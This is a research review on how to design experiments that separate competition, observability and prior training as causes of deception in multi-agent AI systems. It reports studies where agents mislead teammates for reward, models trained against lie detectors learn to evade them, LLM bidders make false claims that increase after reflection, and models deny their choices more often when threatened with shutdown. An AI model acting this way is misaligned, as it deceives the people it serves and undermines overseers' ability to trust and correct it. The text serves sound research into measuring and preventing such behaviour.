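Two agents played games whose payoffs changed at random every round. Both could see all the payoffs, and they exchanged messages before choosing their actions at the same time. After training, each agent's messages helped to predict its own action. The researchers measured this with speaker consistency, the amount by which knowing the message reduces uncertainty about the sender's action. Speaker consistency averaged 0.202 in games with two actions per player.

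They then trained agents with every message replaced by a random one before it arrived. Speaker consistency was 0.198, practically the same as with real messages, although the messages agents sent could not have had any effect. Average rewards were 1.42 with scrambled messages and 1.43 with real ones.

The agents' messages and actions tended to vary together because the same layers of the network produced both. When Lowe and colleagues gave the agents separate networks for talking and acting, speaker consistency fell to 0.028. The listeners had little use for the messages anyway, because they could predict the other player's action about as well from the visible payoffs.

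Counts of action-message mismatches can be misleading, because a network's design can make an agent's messages agree with its actions without any pressure to be honest. Presumably, it could also make them disagree without any pressure to deceive. An experimental arm with scrambled messages shows how much of the pattern would appear anyway.

To measure listening directly, Lowe and colleagues propose the causal influence of communication. The researcher stops the game just before the receiver acts, tries each possible message m while keeping everything else the same, and records the probability of each action a. In standard notation, the influence in one game is

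Σ p(m) p(a | m) log [p(a | m) ÷ p(a)],

summed over all messages and actions. Here p(m) is the probability that the sender would send m, p(a | m) is the probability that the receiver chooses a after m, and p(a) is the receiver's probability of choosing a averaged over the messages. If the message makes no difference, p(a | m) equals p(a) and the influence is zero. The researcher then averages the result over many games.

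In the experiment with random payoffs, the influence was within 2% of its minimum in 89.3% of games with two actions per player and 99.9% of games with eight. For longer games, where trying every message would take too long, Lowe and colleagues suggest trying a small sample of them and tracking the other agents' behaviour for some time afterwards.

Causal influence does not distinguish honesty from deception. In the cup game, suppose the sender says "left" and "right" equally often and the receiver picks the named cup 80% of the time. The influence is about 0.19 (using natural logarithms) whether the messages are all true or all false. It is the same if the receiver distrusts the sender and picks the other cup 80% of the time. A researcher can tell these cases apart only by using the game log and the payoffs.

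### One self-interested agent in a cooperative team

In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) compared results with and without the communication channel to study how an agent exploits a team that relies on its messages.

In their coverage task, six agents explore a grid of 24 by 24 cells, 40% of which contain obstacles. An agent earns 1 point whenever it enters a cell that no agent has visited. It can see the obstacles around it and where it has been, but not the other agents, so the team relies on messages to avoid searching the same places. Each message is a list of numbers that summarises what the sender sees.

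The two other tasks are split coverage and path planning. In split coverage, only cells in the right half of the grid earn points, and the agents have to get there through a single gap. In path planning, 16 agents each try to reach their own goal in a warehouse-like layout where only one agent fits in a cell. An agent earns 1 point for each time step, out of 50, that it spends on its goal.

The experiment had three stages:

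1. The researchers trained all the agents to maximise the team's total reward, and the agents learnt to send truthful messages.
2. They replaced one agent with a self-interested agent, which they trained to maximise only its own reward. The rest of the team stayed frozen, meaning that its parameters no longer changed. They then measured everyone's rewards with the self-interested agent able to communicate and unable to.
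3. They let the team train again in the presence of the self-interested agent.

| Average reward | Coverage | Split coverage | Path planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested agent, with messages, frozen team | 103.7 | 90.9 | 37.7 |
| Self-interested agent, without messages, frozen team | 45.5 | 27.6 | 17.8 |
| Self-interested agent, with messages, retrained team | 32.9 | 10.4 | 5.6 |
| Team member, with messages, frozen team | 45.6 | 34.8 | 8.9 |
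| Team member, without messages, frozen team | 58.6 | 47.5 | 28.0 |
| Team member, with messages, retrained team | 60.8 | 50.8 | 27.1 |

Turning communication on raised the self-interested agent's reward against a frozen team by 128% in coverage, 229% in split coverage and 112% in path planning. Without communication, the agent earned less than the average team member in all three tasks, so its advantage clearly depended on communication.

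The agent's gain hurt its teammates, though not always in the same proportion. In split coverage, the agent gained an extra 63.3 points with messages, while its five teammates lost 12.7 each, or 63.5 in total. The agent was taking cells that the others would have covered. In path planning, it gained 19.9 points while its 15 teammates lost 19.1 each, for a total loss about 14 times the agent's gain.

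Blumenkamp and Prorok also checked whether the messages were false. They trained a separate network to take a cooperative agent's message and reconstruct what that agent had seen. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the reconstruction scored 0.82 for a cooperative agent in the coverage task and 0.29 for the self-interested one. The low score might mean only that the self-interested agent used an unfamiliar code. But the researchers also reconstructed a teammate's estimate of which cells the whole group had covered, and in one set of examples that score fell from 0.84 to 0.38 when the self-interested agent could communicate. The teammates formed a false picture of the grid and the sender benefited, so the functional definition of deception fits well.

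### An arm without a contest

An additional experiment by Blumenkamp and Prorok comes close to varying the channel and the payoffs independently. They walled off the two halves of a grid and put the self-interested agent alone on the left and the team on the right. Messages could still pass through the wall. The agent earned the same with messages as without them, and the team's rewards didn't suffer. When the agent shared the right half with the team, messages again made a large difference.

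This supports their conclusion that agents learn harmful messages when they compete for limited resources. But besides removing the competition, the wall kept the team's movements from affecting the agent, so no message, true or false, could have increased its reward. A better comparison would keep everyone in the same half and give the self-interested agent a share of the team's reward. It would then still gain by influencing its teammates, but would gain most by informing them. For the walled grid, the researchers also report only rewards, so it isn't clear whether the lone agent's messages stayed truthful.

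The size of the messages' benefit is also uncertain. According to the instructions for Blumenkamp and Prorok's code, *Adversarial Comms*, the same trained agent takes the test with and without messages. Cutting the messages only at test time probably exaggerates their benefit, because the agent had learnt to move around a grid full of misled teammates. An agent trained without a channel might well earn more than 45.5. The instructions also describe the cut as between the self-interested agent and the team, which suggests that the agent could neither send messages to its teammates nor receive messages from them.

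A simple extra arm would separate these effects. The researcher could replace each message from the self-interested agent with the one a cooperative agent would have sent from the same position, while the self-interested agent still received messages as usual. Any advantage it lost would have come from its false messages.

Another useful arm would give the replacement agent the same extra training but keep rewarding it for the team's total. If its messages stayed truthful, extra training alone couldn't explain the change. Repeated training runs would help too, since the published standard deviations cover only 100 test episodes.

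### Frozen and adapting receivers

The frozen team had no defence because its members had learnt to trust every message and couldn't learn from later experience. The self-interested agent also had an unusually good way to learn, since the training algorithm could calculate how a small change in its message would alter each teammate's next move. The 103.7 points therefore measure how exploitable the team was to an agent with these advantages, not how much deception would survive among agents that learn from being deceived.

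When the team could adapt, the self-interested agent's reward fell to 32.9, less than it had earned with the frozen team without messages. The team's reward no longer fell when the agent communicated. The team may have learnt to ignore the agent's messages or to read them differently, and measuring the messages' causal influence after retraining would distinguish the two. Some of the fall in the agent's reward may also come from the team's additional practice at the task, and retraining a team with the agent's messages off would test this.

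But the third stage gives the team its own advantage. Piazza and Behzadan (2023), in *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication*, repeated the three stages with the same code and kept the self-interested agent fixed while the team retrained. Blumenkamp and Prorok leave joint training to future work. The result therefore shows that a team can learn to resist one set of lies, but a sender that was still learning might find new ones.

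Letting the receiver learn doesn't always protect it either, because a sender that plans ahead can teach it the wrong lesson. In *Adversarial Cheap Talk* (2023), an adversary could influence only part of what a victim observed, but it used its messages during the victim's training to gain control over the victim at test time.

To find out how long deception lasts, a researcher should start from the same frozen-team result and run three more arms: one where only the team adapts, one where only the sender keeps training, and one where both do. Plotting the receivers' mistakes throughout training would show whether deception dies out or returns as the sender finds new methods. The final rate alone could make a long cycle of deception and discovery look like either success or failure, depending on when training stopped.

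The choice between adapting and frozen receivers also affects the comparison between competitive and non-competitive arms, because adapting receivers will probably learn to rely less on messages in the competitive arm. A study can train senders with adapting receivers and then test them all on the same frozen one.

### Signalling through actions

Closing the message channel doesn't stop an agent from misleading others through its actions, as a pool shark does by losing on purpose. Weights & Biases' *Adversarial Policies in Multi-Agent Settings* describes agents that reliably beat their opponents by acting in ways that confuse them, without really playing the game.

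The agents in the coverage task couldn't see one another, so closing the channel left them few ways to signal. Traders who can see each other's bids have many more ways to signal. If a trader can no longer claim to be short of stock, it may buy a little at a high price to give the same impression. In that case, the deception would continue even though the rate of false messages had fallen to zero.

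Training a new network to guess the sender's private information from its visible actions can show whether those actions inform or mislead. If the guesses become more accurate when the channel closes, the sender has started to put information into its actions. If they become less accurate than guesses made without watching the sender, its actions are misleading, provided that the network was trained on senders that had no reason to mislead.

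The researcher can also test how an action influences the receiver by changing only what the receiver sees of it. For example, one trader could buy ten units while the other trader's screen shows two. Changing the purchase itself would also change how much stock was left in the market, so the researcher couldn't tell which change had affected the receiver.

### A channel that agents may refuse

Most experiments give agents a channel and tell them to write something. This instruction suggests that the designer wants messages, and it rules out silence, which can also be a competitive strategy. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) let the agent decide whether to have a channel.

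The study used two games with four language-model players. In Liar's Bar, players put cards face down, claim that they match a target card and risk a challenge from the next player. In Cleanup, players compete for apples that grow only if somebody cleans a shared river. One player is offered a secret channel. If it accepts, it names a partner, and the channel opens only if the partner also agrees. Refusing carries no stated penalty.

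As a control, some groups never receive an offer of the secret channel. In Liar's Bar, the offer comes at game 20 of 50, so the researchers can compare the later games with the same games in a group that had no offer. They also offer tools that are available to everyone on equal terms, to test whether a player that refuses the secret channel is rejecting an unfair advantage or rejecting tools in general.

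Another version of the offer leaves out that the tool comes from the game's designer. This tests how much a model's willingness to accept the channel depends on the designer's apparent approval. The same control would be useful in any experiment whose instructions come from an apparent authority, because obedience could otherwise be mistaken for a response to competition.

The design needs some changes to study learned deception. Zeng and Rudzicz's channel connects allies, so a researcher studying lies between rivals would offer a channel to the rival instead. The models received no training during the experiment, so the researcher would also need to make the offer before and after training, with and without competition. The main comparison should again include every run, whether or not the agent accepted the channel.

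## Changing what each agent can observe

A researcher can also keep the messages unchanged and change what the agents see. Researchers call this changing the observability of the game, a term that covers at least four changes with different effects.

| What the researcher changes | Effect on the chance to deceive | Effect on competition |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the receiver sees the true state | Removes the gain from lying about it | None |
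| Whether somebody checks claims later | Makes a lie less profitable, but still possible | None, unless a rival does the checking or collects the fine |
| Whether agents see each other's actions or roles | Removes some secrets, but lets agents mislead through visible actions | Payoffs stay the same, but agents can single out rivals |
| Whether agents see a rival's score | Little | Payoffs stay the same, but an agent learns that it has a rival and whether it is behind |

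*DecepEval* also separates opportunity from incentive and conflict. It pairs a neutral version of each test case with one that adds an inducement to deceive.

### Showing the receiver the truth

In the full-information control, the receiver can see where the coin is, as if the cups in the cup game were made of glass, so a false message would gain the sender nothing. The rival, the payoffs and the channel stay the same, and any remaining false statements need another explanation, such as a habit from earlier training, an honest mistake or a flaw in the scoring.

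In the sales experiment, the researcher could give customers the full product description along with the pitch. If pitches with made-up claims about silicone still win more votes, the seller isn't winning by hiding the truth, and the researcher should look at how the simulated customers choose.

False statements probably won't fall to zero, because training may not remove lies that bring neither reward nor penalty. Both arms therefore need the control, as they do when the researcher closes a channel, to compare how far false claims fall in each.

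*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) gives an example of a claim this control would affect. A seller whose cost was $1.29 asked for $1.95 and called it a "fair price". The buyer couldn't see the cost, so it couldn't know that the markup was 51%. The language model that judged the agents' honesty always had complete information, whatever the buyer could see. This is good practice because the standard for honesty shouldn't change between conditions.

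The researcher has to reveal whatever the agents are lying about. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, agents share a stock of natural resources, build industry and armies, and announce whom they will attack next. When the researchers told agents how much of the stock was left, the share of false announcements stayed between 65% and 70%. (According to the introduction, lying decreased, but the results don't show this.) Agents made more empty threats but less often named one target and attacked another. This doesn't rule out hidden information as a cause of the lies, because the agents were lying about attacks, which remained hidden.

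A promise is also harder to reveal than a fact, because when the sender makes it, the sender may not have decided what to do. The researcher can fix this by making the sender commit to an action before it sends the message, then showing the receiver that action.

Finally, a receiver may know the truth but use it poorly. In one test from *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), only the seller knew the buyer's preferences, yet the buyer's payoff rose by 0.070 while the seller's fell slightly. Before relying on a full-information control, the researcher should check that receivers choose correctly when a message contradicts what they can see.

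### Checking claims afterwards

*Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) describes "cheap talk" as messages that don't directly reduce the sender's reward, don't commit the sender to anything and can't be verified. Checking claims afterwards makes them verifiable, and a penalty for lying means that false claims directly reduce the sender's reward.

Let g be what the sender gains from an undetected lie, p what it loses if a check catches the lie, and q the probability of being caught. Both g and p are measured against the payoff from telling the truth. The average gain from lying is

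(1 − q)g − qp,

which is positive when

q < g ÷ (g + p).

If g is 100 and p is 150, lying has a positive expected value when the probability of being caught is below 40%. At 30%, the expected value of a lie is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 = 25. At 66%, it is 0.34 × 100 − 0.66 × 150 = −65.

This assumes that a caught liar loses what it gained. If it keeps the gain and pays a fine of 150, the average gain is g − qp, and the threshold rises to g ÷ p, or about 67%. Lying at a 66% detection rate would then still gain 1 on average. The threshold also depends on the payoff from honesty. Suppose an undetected lie earns 100, a caught one loses 150, and the truth earns 40. Relative to honesty, g is 60 and p is 190, so the threshold falls to 24%.

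The probability q has to be the same in the competitive and non-competitive arms. With the payoffs above, a lie would be worth 25 in an arm with a 30% detection rate and −25 in an arm with a 50% rate, even if competition had no effect. Such a difference can arise by accident. If an auditor checks 90 messages in each arm, and agents send 900 messages without a rival but only 300 with one, the auditor checks 10% of messages in the non-competitive arm and 30% in the competitive arm. It is safer to check each claim with a fixed probability and record how many lies the checks catch.

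Rivals may also check claims, since a seller has good reason to expose a competitor's false ones. This is an effect of competition, so a design shouldn't exclude it entirely. An experiment can include one competitive arm where only an independent checker can verify claims and another where rivals can too. The difference in deception between the two arms measures how much rivals discourage it by exposing it.

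Competition may make g, the gain from an undetected lie, differ between arms. A lie that wins a sale may be worth more if it also pushes a rival into second place. Suppose competition raises g from 100 to 150 while p, the penalty for a detected lie, stays at 150. The detection rate above which the expected loss from lying exceeds the expected gain then rises from 40% to 50%. An agent that calculated perfectly would lie in both arms at a detection rate of 30% and tell the truth in both at 66%. Competition would change its behavior only at rates between 40% and 50%, so a study with a single checking rate could easily miss the effect. Testing several rates and comparing where deception drops off in each arm would be much more informative.

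### What trained agents do when someone checks

Shao, Shimizu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful and Trustworthy IoT AI Agents via Immediate-Penalty Enforcement*, tested a similar condition in a simulated electricity market. Twelve households with solar panels and batteries learnt to bid for electricity or offer it for sale. The auction's payments would make honest bidding the best strategy if the auction always found the most efficient set of trades, but a faster, approximate auction leaves room to profit from a false bid.

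If the approximate auction achieves a share α of the best possible total benefit, and C is the most that one household can add to that total, the gain from a false bid is at most (1 − α)C. A household that is caught pays a fine but keeps its gain, so honesty is best if the fine is greater than

(1 − α)C ÷ q.

With α at 0.7 and a 60% chance of detection, a fine above half of C is enough.

The trained agents behaved much as the formula predicts. With the fine held constant, more than 90% of bids were honest when α was 0.8 or higher, while agents kept making profitable false bds when it was 0.6 or lower. Near 0.7, results varied widely between runs. In a borderline case, agents kept bidding falsely when the fine was halved and reliably bid honestly when it was doubled.

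This is good evidence that learning agents respond to the gain from lying and the size of the penalty. The evidence on the detection rate, q, is weaker. Detection was certain in the standard setting, and Shao and colleagues say they varied the rate but present no results comparing different rates. The study also had no arm without competition.

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) varied how reliably a check caught lies, but their experiment included no rival. In one of their examples, a company's finance chief asks an AI system whether anything unusual has happened. According to its log, the system recommended unsuitable content to children, and it can admit or deny this. The researchers helped label such answers with a lie detector that reads a language model's internal activity, then trained models on the labels. An undetected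 lie was worth 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1.

Here g is 1 and p is 2, so lying should be worthwhile only if the detector catches fewer than a third of lies. The researchers could set the detector to catch from about 35% to 99.8% of the lies in their data, so lying should hardly ever have been worthwhile. Yet some models ended up giving deceptive answers more than 85% of the time.

These models had learnt to evade the detector. Their training method, GRPO, rewards a model for answers it generates itself, which gives it a chance to discover lies that score well. With a sufficiently accurate detector, or a strong enough penalty for moving away from the original model, GRPO produced honest models. Another method, DPO, trains a model on a fixed set of answers, which gives it less chance to discover such lies. DPO kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates.

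The formula treats q as fixed, but an agent that can learn what triggers a detector can lower q. Agents in a competitive arm might do this faster simply because they optimise harder. Random checks against the simulator's log avoid this problem because an agent's wording can't change what the log records. Both arms should also use the same training method and the same penalty for moving away from the original model.

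Checks can matter without a fine if other agents remember who lied. In the resource game from *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, some agents saw a record of how truthful each neighbour had been. The overall rate of lying hardly changed, but attacks after a promise of peace, already rare, became rarer. These agents were not trained on the game, so they had no chance to learn over many games how a bad reputation would harm them.

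### Revealing actions and roles

The same resource game shows how visibility can change a conflict without changing its payoffs. Twenty agents, all running GPT-5-mini, played for up to 40 turns. When they could see their neighbours' resources, the number of attacks nearly tripled, probably because they could pick out weak targets. But games also lasted longer with this information. Without it, 39 of 48 games ended with almost every agent extinct, which left fewer turns to attack. Attacks per turn would therefore be a fairer measure. Each combination of settings also had only one run.

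Hidden roles give agents something to lie about. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) introduces a game in which four blue soldiers try to rescue a general, one red soldier tries to kill him, and one green soldier collects wood. Red can see which team nearby soldiers belong to, but blue and green can't. The soldiers can't send messages, so they can mislead each other only by how they move and shoot.

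The researchers trained two groups of agents, with four runs in each. In one group, red received an extra reward for actions that would mislead others about its role. For each action, they estimated

ρ = probability that a red soldier would take this action ÷ probability the observer would expect from a soldier it can't identify,

and paid a bonus of −log ρ. If a red soldier would take some action 60% of the time, and the observer would expect it only 20% of the time, ρ is 3 and red loses about 1.1 before scaling. If the figures are 10% and 20%, the action makes red look innocent, and it gains about 0.7. When the observer already knows that the soldier is red, the two probabilities are the same and the bonus is zero, as one would expect from the full-information control.

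Red was rewarded directly for shifting beliefs in one group and not in the other. With this bonus, blue soldiers gave an average probability of 0.617 to each player's true role, compared with 0.707 without it. A blue soldier that knew only its own role and the size of each team would have scored 0.659. The 95% confidence intervals for the two groups overlap, but the difference is in the expected direction. The result shows that agents can learn to deceive when they are rewarded directly for it, but it provides little evidence about the effect of competition.

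The group without the bonus is more relevant because red still had opponents and a secret to keep, but red did not learn to deceive. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that deception may have been less useful than they expected, or too hard to learn. Red was also losing badly, with an average score of −8.71, where a loss scores −10 and a win scores 10. An agent that rarely wins gets little reward to learn from, so this result is only weak evidence that competition doesn't lead to deception.

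The green soldier became more deceptive over time, although it never received the bonus and its goal didn't conflict with anyone's. The researchers suspect that red was pretending to be green, so green had to avoid looking green to keep blue from shooting it. If so, an agent can learn to deceive because of a conflict between two other agents, and a study that measures only the competitors would miss this.

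To find out what competition contributes to deception, the researcher could drop the bonus and add two arms. One would keep the opposing goals and show everyone's role. The other would keep the roles hidden and give all the soldiers a shared reward.

### Showing a rival's score

An agent can compete without being shown that it has a rival, as the sales models did when simulated customers compared their pitches. Showing it a rival's score doesn't change the payoffs, but it may lead the agent to take more risks when it falls behind. Researchers can separate the effect of seeing the score from the effect of competing for reward by varying the display and the payoff separately. For example, a seller could see another seller's sales figures while earning a bonus that depends only on its own.

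*On Emergent Communication in Competitive Multi-Agent Teams* comes from Liang and colleagues, who separated payoffs from information in a different way. Each team has one agent that sees an object and another that must name two of its attributes, such as colour and shape, by asking questions in a small invented vocabulary. The researchers added three connections between two such teams, alone and in combination:

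- reward sharing, which makes a team's penalty depend on the other team's result;
- overhearing, which lets a team read the other's conversation;
- task sharing, which shows a team the other's object and question.

They also trained single teams with a harsher penalty or a larger network, and pairs of teams with no connection. The table shows accuracy on new objects, averaged over ten runs.

| Connection between the teams | Winning team | Losing team |
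|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| Task sharing | 53.1% | 41.7% |
| Overhearing | 65.7% | 23.1% |
| Overhearing and task sharing | 75.8% | 41.1% |
| Reward sharing | 68.5% | 43.8% |
| Reward sharing and task sharing | 68.9% | 26.7% |
| Reward sharing and overhearing | 78.3% | 28.3% |
| All three | 77.2% | 28.9% |

Information alone may explain much of the improvement in communication that Liang and colleagues attribute to competition. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), a review of the field, repeats their conclusion that competition improves communication. Overhearing and task sharing leave the rewards unchanged, so the arms that use only these have no competition in the sense used here. One such arm raised the winning team's accuracy to 75.8%, nearly matching the best arm with reward sharing. It also had the highest average across both teams, about 58%, compared with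 53% for reward sharing with overhearing and 48% for unconnected teams. Accuracy varied a great deal between runs, so the exact order is uncertain.

Even with reward sharing, the teams barely compete. Liang and colleagues say they study competition for performance, in which each team has its own resources and tries to do better in response to the other's results, rather than competition for a limited supply. A team that answers correctly earns a fixed reward R whether the other team is right or wrong. A team that answers wrongly loses 10R if the other is also wrong and 100R if the other is right, so a team benefits from the other's failure only when it fails itself.

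The experiment measured only accuracy and how closely messages were related to actions, but a few changes would let it measure deception too. A correct answer would have to earn more when the other team was wrong, which would give each team a reason to mislead eavesdroppers. The researcher could then compare how accurately a team answers questions about the other team's object with and without overhearing that team's conversation. If overhearing made the answers less accurate, the conversation would be misleading the listeners.

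## Separating what training taught from what the model already did

A language model can deceive before an experiment begins. Its pretraining text includes bluffs, sales talk and courtroom dramas, and a prompt that describes a contest may lead it to act like a ruthless contestant whatever the rewards are. If it deceives after training with a rival, it may have learnt to do so during that training or may have done so all along.

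Agents trained from scratch avoid this problem. Noukhovitch and colleagues used small networks that had never been trained on human text, so such training could not explain their messages. But these agents have to discover deception by trial and error, and if they never do, as may have happened to the red soldier in Aitchison and colleagues' game, competition will look harmless. A language model already knows how to deceive, and competition might only make it do so more often. Experiments on agents trained from scratch can't detect this effect, and their results may have little bearing on the systems people use.

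### Measuring a model at several stages

Researchers can keep the realism by measuring the same kind of model at different stages of its training. Abdulhai and colleagues compared base models, which have only learnt to predict text, with versions that had also learnt to follow instructions. Their prompts either didn't mention deception, asked for it, or asked the model to get the best result it could. A gap between the two versions suggests that the later training changed the model's tendency to deceive, although the gap could also arise because base models are worse at following any prompt.

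He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, measured Qwen3-4B at three stages. The model played games such as Werewolves, in which one side has to conceal its role from the majority. It first learnt to imitate turns from games that stronger models had won, then trained by reinforcement learning on its own wins and losses. Measuring between these steps is useful because imitation could teach a model to bluff before it has earned any reward for winning.

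| Win rate of the hidden side | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the opponent used in training | 45.8% | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Against an opponent it had never met | 26.7% | 37.5% | 37.5% |

Reinforcement learning added 22.5 percentage points to the win rate against the familiar opponent and nothing against the new one. Win rates don't measure deception, but what the hidden side learnt from competing seems to have worked mainly against the familiar opponent. Comparing only the untrained and fully trained models would have made the gains from imitation look like effects of competition too.

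### Bidders that lied from the start

The bidding experiment in *Evolving Deception* shows how much agents can deceive before any adaptation. In each of 50 scenarios, a client describes a job and two agents bid for it. Each has a private profile listing its real costs, skills and limits. In one scenario, the client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. A junior developer would need 21 days and at least $3,500, while a senior one would need 10 days and at least $6,500. Neither can meet both conditions, so a full and honest bid has to admit that it would miss the deadline or exceed the budget.

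GPT-4o played the client and checked the bids against the profiles. The bidders were six language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When each bidder sent a single proposal and its instructions didn't mention deception, 84% to 94% of sessions contained at least one falsehood, depending on the model. With explicit permission to misrepresent the profile, the range was 90% to 98%.

Each agent then adapted by reviewing a session, working out why it had won or lost, and rewriting its own instructions once. Its parameters did not change. The table gives averages across the six models when they had no permission to deceive.

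| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions won | 6% | 37% |
| Sessions with at least one falsehood | 88% | 94% |
| Turns containing a falsehood | 48% | 63% |
| False claims per session | 3.3 | 3.7 |

All six models moved in the same direction on all four measures, which is decent evidence that reflecting on results somewhat increased lying in agents that already lied. The share of sessions with a falsehood could hardly rise, so the share of turns should be more informative, but it is hard to interpret. If each bidder sends one proposal per session, the two shares should be identical. The "before" figures exactly match those for single proposals, yet they show falsehoods in 88% of sessions and 48% of turns. The adaptation procedure also uses sessions of five turns. If the "after" figures come from these longer sessions, the agents had more chances to say something false.

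Every arm included competition, since each bidder's instructions began with the statement that it was competing against another agent to win a deal. It is also unclear whether the losers lost to a rival. In the single-proposal sessions, the two bidders together won only about 8% of the time, although the client was instructed to name one of them as the winner. If the client usually turned both down, the agents were learning to satisfy a client, and a lone bidder could have learnt the same thing.

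The researchers also guided the agents' reflection in three ways, using three models and ten scenarios. For neutral guidance, they asked the agent how it could do better. For honesty guidance, they warned it that getting caught in a lie would ruin its reputation. For deception guidance, they told it that "Ethics are secondary to victory." All these agents had a rival and permission to deceive, so the comparison shows how agents respond to advice about lying but does not measure the effect of competition.

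The results of honesty guidance are also odd. Gemini won every session after receiving it, and about 40% of turns contained a falsehood, compared with 82% for Gemini after neutral guidance. But Gemini and Kimi K2 made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session after honesty guidance, while agents with neutral guidance made about 3.7. The researchers interpret the increase as greater rhetorical effort, but they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims. By that definition, the agents given honesty guidance made more deceptive claims in fewer turns.

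Adaptation through instructions lets an experimenter read what the agent wrote and test it elsewhere. A fresh copy of the model could receive the rewritten instructions in a setting without a rival. If it lied more than a copy with the original instructions, the new text would be enough to explain the increase. Deleting the text would restore the original agent, which isn't possible after training has changed the parameters. It would also be easy to add the missing arm, in which a lone bidder goes through the same cycle of reflection and rewriting while a client accepts or rejects its proposals.

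### Permission and threats in the prompt

The agents in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* didn't learn, so their false declarations, 44% without permission to lie and 65% with it, were GPT-5-mini's response to reading the rules of a competitive game.

Agents made nearly 19,000 declarations. Most of the false ones were bluffs, in which an agent announced an attack and then held back, or diversions, in which it attacked a different neighbour from the one it had named. Agents promised peace and then attacked in only about 0.4% to 2% of cases. Allowing agents to lie doubled the share of diversions from 17% to 34%, which accounts for most of the overall rise.

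Permission changes the prompt's wording but not the payoffs, and that alone can evidently move the rate of false declarations by 21 percentage points. This is as large as many effects that researchers might want to attribute to competition. The 44% rate is harder to interpret, because agents announced their attacks a turn ahead and some probably changed plans. Every version of the game also let agents attack one another, so there is no rate without competition to compare it with.

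*Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026) separates a contest from its stakes. A model secretly picks an object from a short list, such as apple, banana, orange and pear, and answers yes-or-no questions about it. It also records its choice in a separate field of each reply. The researchers then copy the conversation once for each object and ask in each copy whether the model chose that object. A truthful model says yes in exactly one copy. If it says no in all of them, the researchers count the game as deceptive.

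| Share of games with deception | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The model loses if it says yes to the right object | 0% | 1.28% | 0.32% |
| The same, and losing means immediate shutdown | 0% | 26.72% | 42.00% |

Each condition had 300 games, so defining a loss produced about four deceptive games for Gemini and one for Qwen. The shutdown threat kept the same contest and added a consequence. For these two models, then, the consequence increased deception far more than the contest did. If Marioriyad and colleagues had left out the middle condition, readers could have mistaken the whole increase for an effect of competition. Ma and colleagues' debate prompt has this weakness because it both described a zero-sum game and threatened the loser with removal.

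A condition that threatens shutdown without a contest would complete the comparison. For example, the prompt could warn that a faulty maintenance program shuts down any session in which the model confirms its object. If Qwen's deception rate stayed near 42%, the contest would not be needed to produce the deception. The whole comparison covers only how models respond to a described situation, since they received no reward and no training.

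### Where the deceptive strategy came from

All three studies describe deception as something that emerged. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) argues that such claims often go too far by treating deceptive behaviour in a new setting as evidence that the model developed the strategy independently, an error it calls "emergence misattribution". Someone who reads out a misleading script may deceive listeners without having devised the deception. A prompt can supply such a script or activate one the model learned in training. Likewise, a goal that a prompt gives a character isn't necessarily a goal of the model playing it.

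To test this, Shkolnikov reused the insider-trading scenario, at the point where the manager asks the trading system, Alpha, whether it knew about the merger in advance. Shkolnikov measured how much probability two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, assigned to the concealing answer relative to the truthful one. The shortest prompt gave only Alpha's role. A longer one added the goal of keeping the profits and a rule that admitting the tip would forfeit them. The longest also told Alpha to present the trade as the result of public analysis.

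Adding this tactic raised the preference for concealment by 48 percentage points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, compared with the prompt that gave only a goal and a reason to conceal. Shkolnikov acknowledges that the models might still be able to devise deceptive strategies, and that this experiment was not preregistered. The tactic is also an instruction, so part of the increase may be obedience. Comparing the role prompt with the motive prompt would be more useful for studying competition, because a rival usually gives an agent a reason to lie without telling it how.

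Another result suggests that models partly act out a role. Telling Alpha to maximise quarterly returns raised Gemma's preference for concealment by 12 percentage points when concealment protected the profits, and by 3 points when it forfeited them. If the model had really been pursuing returns, the instruction should have reduced its preference for concealment in the second case. The finding is exploratory because the models did poorly on questions testing whether they understood these payoffs.

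Shkolnikov's argument applies most clearly to the sustainability game, where the prompt supplied the conflict and the agents never learnt from their results. It applies less clearly to *Lying to Win*, where the threat supplied a motive but the prompt didn't tell the model to deny every object, and the rules declared a game invalid if it did. The models had to work out the tactic or draw it from their training text, and many fictional computers lie to avoid being switched off. In *Evolving Deception*, the agents wrote their own new instructions after seeing the results of their bids, which comes closer to developing a strategy, but they were refining a behaviour that already appeared in 88% of sessions.

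The argument also sets a higher standard than a causal study of competition needs. Suppose a model learnt to bluff from poker manuals, and training with a rival makes it bluff twice as often as training without one. Competition still caused the increase, even though the strategy came from the manuals. If both arms start from the same model and use the same prompt, the manuals can't explain the difference between them. If only one arm's prompt mentions a rival, they could, because the mention alone may lead the model to bluff as it learnt to from the manuals.

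### Crossing the wording with the payoffs

Models can respond more strongly to the words in a game than to its payoffs. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) describes versions of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The larger models nearly always cooperated when the options were named "Cooperate" and "Defect", even after the researchers rescaled the payoffs. When the options were renamed "Circle" and "Square", all four models switched to an erratic mixture of the two.

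The story around a game also affects how models play it. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that models cooperate about 31 percentage points more often when a prompt describes friends sharing than when it describes a business deal with the same payoffs. The estimate relies on reconstructed published rates instead of new runs, so its exact size is doubtful.

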